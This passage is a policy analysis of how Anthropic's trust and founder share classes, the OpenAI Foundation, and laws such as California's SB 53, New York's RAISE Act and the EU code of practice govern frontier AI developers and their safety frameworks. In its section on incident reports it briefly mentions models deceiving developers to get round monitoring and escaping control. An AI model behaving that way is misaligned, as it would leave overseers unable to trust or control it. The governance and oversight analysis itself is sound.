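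A majority of the remaining founders decides how the founders' share votes. There are seven now, so four of them can settle a general vote. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal, 60% of the share's votes go to it as well, and it passes. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the other shareholders, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences in private.

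The founders hold more than 50.1% of the vote, because they also own Class A stock. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven has about 240 million shares, or 1.68 billion in total, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares overall. So the founders own about a tenth of all shares, and a larger fraction of the shares that vote, since Class N does not. A tenth of the Class A vote adds 5 percentage points, bringing them to about 55%. If they give away 80% of their stock, as they have pledged, and the new owners vote it independently, the founders would still have about 51%.

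When shares change hands, the new owners may not vote them independently. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists two irrevocable proxies among the documents Anthropic filed, which let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares that two charities own.

### What the trust and the founders can do without each other

If the trustees conclude that the chief executive is taking reckless risks, they can't dismiss him themselves. Popular AI notes that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. But they can replace any or all of their four directors, who could then outvote the other three and appoint a new chief executive. No stockholder vote is necessary. It is unclear how much replacing him would change if he kept his place in the founders' company, where he would still help decide general votes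 and the election of three directors.

This works only if the trust keeps its seats filled. In early October 2026, loops found one of the trust's four board seats vacant, so the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. The charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors could have lost a vote on an ordinary question, such as whether to delay a product, even if they all agreed. The trust could have prevented this by filling the vacancy, as loops urged.

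The founders can elect three directors and pass or defeat most stockholder proposals, but they can't remove a director whom the trust elected. They also can't easily rewrite the charter, because only the board can propose an amendment and the trust's directors are a majority of the full board. The founders can vote down an amendment they dislike, but their 50.1% doesn't let them pass one that the trust's directors refuse to propose.

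The trust holds the only Class T share, so an amendment that damaged the rights of that class would also need the trust's consent. Under the charter alone, each side can block the other but not abolish it. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as extremely difficult to change because several parties would have to agree.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Two readers of Anthropic's documents seem to disagree about who has the final say. loops examined the charter in force before the offering and found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. One clause allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Three weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

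They were reading different documents. The charter loops studied had no Class F or Class E, which Anthropic created for the offering. loops expected another amendment to add special votes for the founders. loops also did not think the trust was safe from stockholders, because the trust agreement, then private, presumably contained an override. That guess fits the failsafe in the 2023 design.

Both can be right, because the trust may have a veto over changes to the charter and still be exposed to changes in its own agreement. This is a version of Suber's see-saw, in which a rule protected from one method of amendment may be vulnerable to another.

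The two readings don't establish what vote an override requires. The cover of the prospectus says only that employees may vote on "certain limited matters", and Mowshowitz's summary gives no figure. The trust agreement or the new charter should specify the figure. Until someone checks those documents, Mowshowitz's conclusion is a credible report that an override exists, but it doesn't show how hard the override is to use.

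The arithmetic depends on which of two forms the override takes. One possibility is a supermajority of the general vote, as the 2023 descriptions suggest. The founders' share would supply 50.1 points, and the rest would have to come from Class A. With a threshold of $t$ percent, the fraction of Class A votes that the founders need is

$$\frac{t-50.1}{49.9}.$$

The table shows this for some possible thresholds. The last column assumes the founders own a tenth of Class A and vote it the same way.

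| Threshold, as a share of the general vote | Class A votes needed | Votes needed from other Class A holders |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 33% | 26% |
| 75% | 50% | 44% |
| 85% | 70% | 67% |
| 90% | 80% | 78% |

No coalition could reach any of these thresholds without the founders' share, because Class A amounts to only 49.9% in total. This changes the concern critics had in 2023, that a few big investors might combine against the trustees. Amazon and Google now hold mainly nonvoting stock. Under a supermajority rule of this kind, the founders could block any attempt to override the trust, and at a two-thirds threshold they could override it themselves with only about a quarter of the other Class A votes.

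Mowshowitz's reading suggests the other possibility, that the founders' class and the employees' class must each consent. The employees' class, Class E, has no share in the general vote, so employees could hardly help the founders reach a percentage of that vote. A separate vote would explain how employees could be decisive. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported before the filing that employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

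In that case the public's votes wouldn't matter. Four founders could commit the founders' share, and if employees decided by simple majority, half of their votes plus one would complete the override. A higher threshold would let a minority of employees protect the trust.

Employees would decide such a dispute, and some are well placed to do so because they have seen the test results and know whether a safety complaint is serious. But they also work for the executives, and many will own stock whose price depends on the next release. Rijo reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E stock, so someone who leaves in protest for another AI developer also gives up the vote. At OpenAI in 2023, an employee revolt helped return the chief executive to his post. If the trust expects Anthropic's staff to side with the founders, it may decide not to start a fight it would lose.

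### What happens as the founders leave

Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then it stays at 50.1% even as founders leave, so the power becomes concentrated in fewer people. When only three remain, two who agree can control the whole share.

A founder who gives away 98% of their shares can also still have a say over the controlling vote. Founders can therefore be generous without losing control, but this weakens the usual argument for founder control, which is that people with a large stake will bear the cost of their own mistakes.

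Once the share lapses, Class A holders will decide general votes, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will also then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Because only one group's terms end each year, a hostile buyer would find it harder to take over the board quickly. The report notes that large American companies have mostly replaced this arrangement with annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders.

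The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. It would certainly be the most powerful single party, since it would choose most of the board and no longer face a founders' majority. It might still be subject to an override, depending on how the documents are drafted. If an override requires the founders' consent, that power might end with their share, leaving nobody able to overrule the trustees. If the founders' role in the override passes to Class A holders, investors would gain a power over the trust that they lack today.

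Anthropic has also planned for the end of Class T. According to KSL, its stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Even if someone uncommitted to the mission acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. On their own, those provisions are a weak protection, much weaker than the power to choose the directors, because directors can satisfy their balancing duty so easily.

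### What Anthropic has published

For three years, outsiders had to judge the trust without seeing the trust agreement, its central document. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement, along with its charter and bylaws. Loops's complaint that the trust agreement is secret was fair when made but is now out of date.

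Some details of Anthropic's agreements remain private. Rijo found that the company had blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the capacity figures attached to Amazon's. American securities rules let a company redact information that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial. loops identified a voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined, and suggested that it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo's summary of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but no separate voting agreement.

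The revenue targets matter because a company can have a clear right to halt a release and still be afraid to use it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Zinner reports that $10 billion of conditional financing from Google remained available after the offering. If a pause delayed that money, Google could affect the decision without having a vote or making a request. Zinner also reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance the rent on it, and has bought about $1 billion of the company's stock.

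Anthropic has some protection against such pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand even before it went public, so losing one installment wouldn't ruin it. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic looks able to afford a pause of a few weeks, but it might not be able to afford a year.

### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

OpenAI's structure is simpler on paper. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. The foundation holds 26% of the shares, which would not ordinarily guarantee control, but it can appoint and remove every director of the corporation, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses four out of seven.

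The foundation could therefore replace the whole board if the board refused to stop a dangerous project, and the new directors could replace the chief executive. The foundation wouldn't need the consent of Microsoft, the employees or any other shareholder. By this measure, it comes closer than Anthropic's trust to being a final authority. Investors can't vote out the foundation's own directors, because a nonprofit has no shareholders.

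The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because state attorneys general supervise charities. California's recorded OpenAI's commitments in a memorandum of understanding. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum confirms the foundation's power over directors and sets out the authority of its safety committee. Because the agreement is with a state official, OpenAI's leaders can't rewrite it by passing a resolution, as they could with their own policy.

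Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced her own terms for OpenAI on 28 October 2025. On safety and security questions, directors of its commercial company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of public benefit corporation directors, who may weigh profit against safety. OpenAI must also give her advance notice of significant governance changes.

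Advance notice lets the attorney general object to a change, or prepare a lawsuit, before the change takes effect, but it doesn't entitle her to forbid it. Without notice, she might learn of a new voting rule only after the people who benefited from it had used it. How useful the notice is depends on what OpenAI considers "significant" and on how closely the attorney general's staff follow an industry outside their usual work. Voters elect both attorneys general, so a successor could take less interest.

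### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not to the commercial company. It can require changes to safety procedures, and it can halt a release even if the release meets the company's own thresholds. That power is valuable because the thresholds cover only the dangers the company expected when it set them. If testers found a kind of harm that the safety framework didn't mention, the committee could stop the release without first persuading the company to amend the framework.

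The chief executive or a designee normally decides on releases, and the committee acts as a second reviewer that can block a release but cannot force one the chief executive opposes. This is close to requiring both to approve, except that the committee must intervene to stop a release. If it is slow, busy or badly informed, the release goes ahead.

Stokel-Walker describes the committee's power as one over releases. It is less clear whether the committee could order OpenAI to stop training a model or using it internally, and some dangers arise at those stages. For example, staff might give a model access to the company's own computer systems months before its release. The foundation could still replace directors, but that would be a much slower way to shut off a running system.

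The committee's independence also depends on the foundation's board. Stokel-Walker reports that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. These directors would be voting on their own removal if the foundation considered dismissing the company's board. Any of them who had approved a risky release would be unlikely to decide that it justified a new board.

The advantage of overlap is that a foundation director who attends the company's board meetings learns of plans early, while a separate foundation might hear only what executives chose to pass on. OpenAI has tried to get this benefit without the conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer. Delaware's terms gave OpenAI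 a year to have at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the commercial board, so Christiano's appointment appears to meet that deadline as well as address a criticism.

Two directors who sit only on the foundation's board can ask awkward questions and warn the attorneys general, but they can't outvote a larger group who sit on both boards. Requiring most of the foundation's directors to have no seat on the commercial board would do more to separate the overseer from the company.

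### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have nothing equivalent to the trust or the foundation. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) established an ordinary Delaware corporation with no public benefit purpose. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its votes through a class of stock with ten votes per share. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes by the same method. He is also the chief executive, so the person who decides whether to release a model can defeat any shareholder's attempt to change who decides. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Anthropic's founders have control similar to Zuckerberg's over general votes, but not over most of the board.

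### Are the trustees and directors independent?

Legal powers matter little if the people who hold them won't use them. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thought this might preserve the mission, since founders would look for people who shared it, but that it also raised questions about independence. Because trustees elect their successors, the founders' early choices could influence the trust long afterward.

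Mowshowitz complains instead that the trust, though a good governance body, is not an AI safety body. Its membership gives him some support. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants the trust to have, but none of the four trustees as of October 2026, when the fifth seat was empty, had made a career in it. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who advises the government on national security.

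How much this matters depends on the trust's job. Choosing sensible directors takes judgment about people, and Bernanke in particular has experience of an institution that must resist pressure from those it regulates. Noticing that a risk report omits an important test takes technical knowledge. The trustees can hire advisers who have that knowledge, but only if they realize they need them.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, Reuters named its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected Narasimhan and, loops infers, Liddell too, so the members don't depend on the founders for their seats. The nominations and governance committee is less independent. Nasdaq normally expects companies to staff this committee with independent directors, but it exempts a company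 when one holder controls the election of most of the board. The trust's power over the board, which was meant to make the board more independent, qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, and the company has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plans. In its filing, the company defends the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." That may be true of the present founders, who could have made more money by selling control. But it is a claim about seven people's character and judgment, and outside checks exist to protect the public if such a claim is wrong.

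OpenAI's critics focus on money. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, considers the 2025 settlement better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have made charitable grants and had little control over the business. But she still worries about directors who serve on both boards, because "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation's 26% stake adds to the problem because every successful product increases what the foundation can give to charity, which gives even directors with no personal investment a respectable reason to approve a release. Anthropic's trust avoids that conflict because it has no economic interest in the company, but a coalition of founders and employees may be able to overrule it.

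## What laws and regulators require when a developer changes its rules

American corporate law lets a developer rewrite its safety framework by any procedure it likes, but three newer laws add some conditions. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require the largest developers to publish a framework and explain any important change to it. The EU AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, gets a similar result through a voluntary code of practice. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before changing its rules.

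### Whom the laws cover and what a framework must contain

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but only a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to publish a framework. *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, a comparison of the two states' statutes by the law firm Davis Polk, notes that New York uses the same two thresholds. A well-funded startup with little revenue could therefore train a very capable model without having to publish a framework.

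The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to recognize dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework, and how the company revisits and updates the document. The company itself writes the account of how its framework changes.

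According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with weak safeguards can comply by describing them accurately. New York's slightly stricter wording requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, which gives the state better grounds to object to a vague document.

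Both states' laws cover only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. Harm that builds up across many small incidents doesn't count.

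The EU AI Act covers companies that offer a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The details are in the safety and security chapter of a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that haven't signed must show another way that they comply with the Act.

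Signatories promise more than American law requires. Their frameworks must define levels of risk, the safeguards planned for each level, and who in the company is responsible for what. They also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they have set themselves beforehand, and they must show a regulator both the criteria and the judgment.

### What a developer must do after a change

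New York's duty appears in the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and matches California's almost word for word. The European column describes the duties of companies that signed the code's safety chapter.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes count | A "material modification" | A "material modification" | Any update |
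| Who must receive the new text | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary if needed to deal with the risks |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Explanation | A published justification | A published justification | A changelog giving how and why the framework changed |
| Routine review | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly, and sooner if the framework may have become inadequate |
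| Can an official veto the new text? | No | No | No, though the Commission can act against the model |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification". In practice the developer first decides whether a change is material, and an attorney general who disagrees has to find the change and go to court. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend better definitions of the models and companies the law covers, but not of this term. New York could settle what counts as material sooner, because the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which gave the RAISE Act its final form, allows a new state office to issue regulations.

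Under the American rules, developers publish their justification for a change, while under the European rules they send it to a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) draws a similar contrast for reports on individual models. Publication lets researchers and journalists compare the old text with the new, but companies may redact trade secrets and security details. The AI Office can read everything, though outsiders can't easily tell whether it has read carefully.

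### A weakened safeguard under the three laws

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside firm will spend four weeks trying to get each new model to help with cyberattacks, and that before release the developer will fix any problems the firm finds. On Monday 1 March 2027, with a rival about to launch, the developer replaces this with one week of testing by its own staff. It releases the model on Wednesday 10 March.

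If the company had kept the old text and skipped the test, it would have broken its own framework and could have faced a civil penalty under SB 53. It may avoid the penalty by changing the text first. It then has until 31 March, three weeks after the model came out, to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime, so California's attorney general could argue that the version still on its website does.

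A reader who remembered the promise might notice the firm's absence earlier, in the transparency report that the company must publish on or before the day of release. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The justification must also be reasonably honest. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The company would be taking a legal risk if it called the old test redundant when its own staff had reported the opposite. But the statute doesn't require a good reason for dropping a safeguard, so the company could truthfully write that its competitors don't run such a test.

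The company might still break the law by ignoring its own amendment rule. If its framework requires the board to approve changes and the chief executive made one alone, the company has failed to comply with the framework. This is the most useful thing SB 53 does for internal governance, because it lets a state official enforce a company's promise about procedure. But a company can write an undemanding procedure, or use the existing one to adopt a looser one, as in Suber's paradox.

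New York's attorney general would be in much the same position. The new state office has more discretion, because the law lets it consider further reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. It could perhaps require notice before a change takes effect, but requiring its consent would probably exceed its authority, which covers reporting and publication.

The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, so weakening a safeguard wouldn't make it out of date. Listed companies disclose little even about their owners, because they must name only holders of at least half the company, whereas private companies must name everyone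 with 5%. It is unclear whether the founders' share at Anthropic, which carries votes but no profits, would count.

In Europe, a company that had signed the code would have to give the AI Office the new framework by Monday 8 March. The office would have two days before the release, enough to ask questions but hardly enough to test a model. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation, with outside experts if it wishes. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

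So the Commission could insist on protection as good as the old test provided, or take the model off the European market, but it could not strike out the amendment itself. These statutes give American officials no similar powers, though Delaware's terms for OpenAI do require advance notice of significant governance changes.

All three laws focus on frameworks and models. A company that abolished a safety committee named in its framework would have to publish the change. But if it altered a trust agreement or a class of voting stock that the framework didn't mention, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not require it to justify the change.

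### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A regulator that only reads a company's documents learns what the company chose to include. Incident reports and staff who come forward can reveal some of what the documents leave out.

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't yet concluded that one has. Both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

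The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. The European code covers more. It calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights, and within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

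Large developers must also send both states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months. A developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying California in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to it. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will mostly see anonymized totals. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later.

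SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger, they can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The company may not punish them for doing so or bind them by contract to stay silent. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding a director only from reports about that director.

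Other employees, such as an engineer who happens to see a test result, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Davis Polk observes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and protects workers of every kind, but it is probably little help to staff in San Francisco.

Reports from staff matter most for the kind of amendment described above. Employees who ran the old test would know whether the company's justification was true, and SB 53 protects them if they tell the attorney general it was false.

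### Penalties and enforcement so far

In California, only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state office can also fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Victims cannot sue under either statute. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

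For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California, or 0.002% of a year's sales, and $1.5 billion in Europe. A few weeks' lead over a rival could easily be worth more than $1 million, so the American penalties probably work mainly by embarrassing the developer, or by establishing a violation that plaintiffs might use in other lawsuits.

Enforcement has barely begun. No penalty against a developer appears to have been announced under SB 53, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. New York is still setting up enforcement of its RAISE Act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the state's oversight office had its first full-time employee and that the governor was considering further requirements,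 such as a "kill switch". In November the attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the act, and the office opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026) describes a state center that will provide independent safety testing of frontier models, drawing on institutions across New York. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to hand over models for testing. If they cooperate, the state could check a developer's justification for changing its rules.

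### Federal law and attempts to override the states

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety, and the federal government has spent much of the past year trying to restrain the states. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to preempt it by overriding it with federal law. SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

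Several bills would preempt state AI laws in exchange for federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of leading developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July.

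Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. A developer could still loosen its own framework, but the government could block an unsafe model even if the new framework allowed its release. The draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed it and a later administration declined to use the blocking power, the public might have less information about framework changes than SB 53 provides now.

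### Amodei's principles and the employees' statement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to bind companies like his own. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals already included a federal power to block risky models. They would also require developers to publish a risk report every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a further provision for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose a lenient one. The proposals address a weakness in both state laws, which require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but don't require it to use any.

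In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- Evaluators would be embedded in the companies, as Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.
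- The government would be able to pace the frontier, or control how fast the most advanced systems improve.

The first three would mostly give officials better information, but a developer that reached a speed limit couldn't get past it by amending its framework. Amodei calls the essay an early outline. The difficult part will be defining a limit that an inspector can measure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei arguing that a federal bill should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but he objects to the theory behind Anthropic's conduct, that a leading company can pull others into a "race to the top" on safety. He thinks the standard at the top is still "woefully inadequate", and that leading the race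 also speeds up everyone else.

Many employees of Amodei's competitors share the concern about pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, carries signatures from 1,171 staff at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They write that these tools don't yet exist, and they want the option to slow down rather than a slowdown now.

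The signatories argue that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which helps explain why companies loosen their frameworks. A promise to pause is hard to keep if rivals carry on, so a board has a respectable argument for dropping it. A rule that binds every developer would remove that argument. The signatures are good evidence that insiders feel this pressure, but weaker evidence that governments could build tools that work across borders, which few of the signatories have had to attempt.

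### Who should write and change the standards

While Congress debates, three of the companies are planning their own regulator. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027.

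The usual worry about such a body is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. A leader has an interest in rules that keep everyone in their present positions. Leading companies could also write standards that they already meet and that newcomers can't afford to. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the body, though Zuckerberg, as a competitor, has his own interest in the matter.

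Defenders of industry standards can answer that government agencies are also open to capture and lack expertise. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and New York's office had one full-time employee three months before its law took effect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, arguing that the duties it lists have to be carried out in sequence and have prerequisites it doesn't state. An official can't judge whether a company was right to drop a test until there are accepted tests to compare it with and people able to run them.

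That is at least as much a reason to build up public expertise as to leave the job to companies. Staff can move to a public agency, and developers can pay for the agency without controlling it. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, so the office won't depend on the legislature to pay all its staff. Those developers don't choose the office's head or set its budget.

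A better argument for an industry body is that it can act faster than a legislature. Amodei wrote in June that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A committee of engineers could adopt a new test within weeks of discovering a new danger, while a statute that prescribed particular tests might be out of date before it took effect. Legislatures can partly solve this by setting the duty in law and leaving the details to a regulator or a code, as New York and the EU have done.

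But a body that can tighten its standards in weeks can also loosen them that quickly. FINRA is a poor precedent for doing without the government, because it has to file proposed rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that publishes them for comment and can reject most of them. Brokers who deal with the public also generally have to belong to FINRA. The AI companies' plan, as reported, has no equivalent of the commission. If all three companies found the same safeguard inconvenient at the same time, they could agree to drop it, and each could then cite the industry standard to justify removing it from its own framework.

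## How companies have amended their own safety frameworks

AI developers began revising their safety frameworks before any law required them to explain the changes. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and each has made large revisions since. Readers can compare the versions to see which commitments a company made and when it dropped any of them.

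### Who has to approve a change

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI model evaluator METR, lists plans for updating the policy as one of the features companies' policies share. The companies differ in who must agree to a change.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. The trust has no vote on the framework, but it chooses most of the directors, so they have reason to listen to it.

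Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The board can reverse the decision. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster."

Google's management controls Google DeepMind's framework, since no trust or foundation oversees the company. None of the three companies has to tell the public about a change in advance, so outsiders usually learn of it on the day it takes effect.

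### The main revisions since 2023

In this table, "looser" means the company may now do something the old text ruled out, or do less than the old text required. "Tighter" means the reverse.

| Date | Version | Main changes | Direction | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Doubled the time between full evaluations to six months; replaced fixed tests and safeguards with general requirements; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed | Long changelog and a review of past compliance |
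| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Recommended a security level for each threshold; addressed deceptive AI; made some protections depend on what rivals do | Mixed | Explanatory post |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a weapons threshold; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Short argument |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Made AI self-improvement a category of its own; stopped tracking persuasion; allowed weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system | Mixed | Change log and announcement |
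| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Looser | Short argument |
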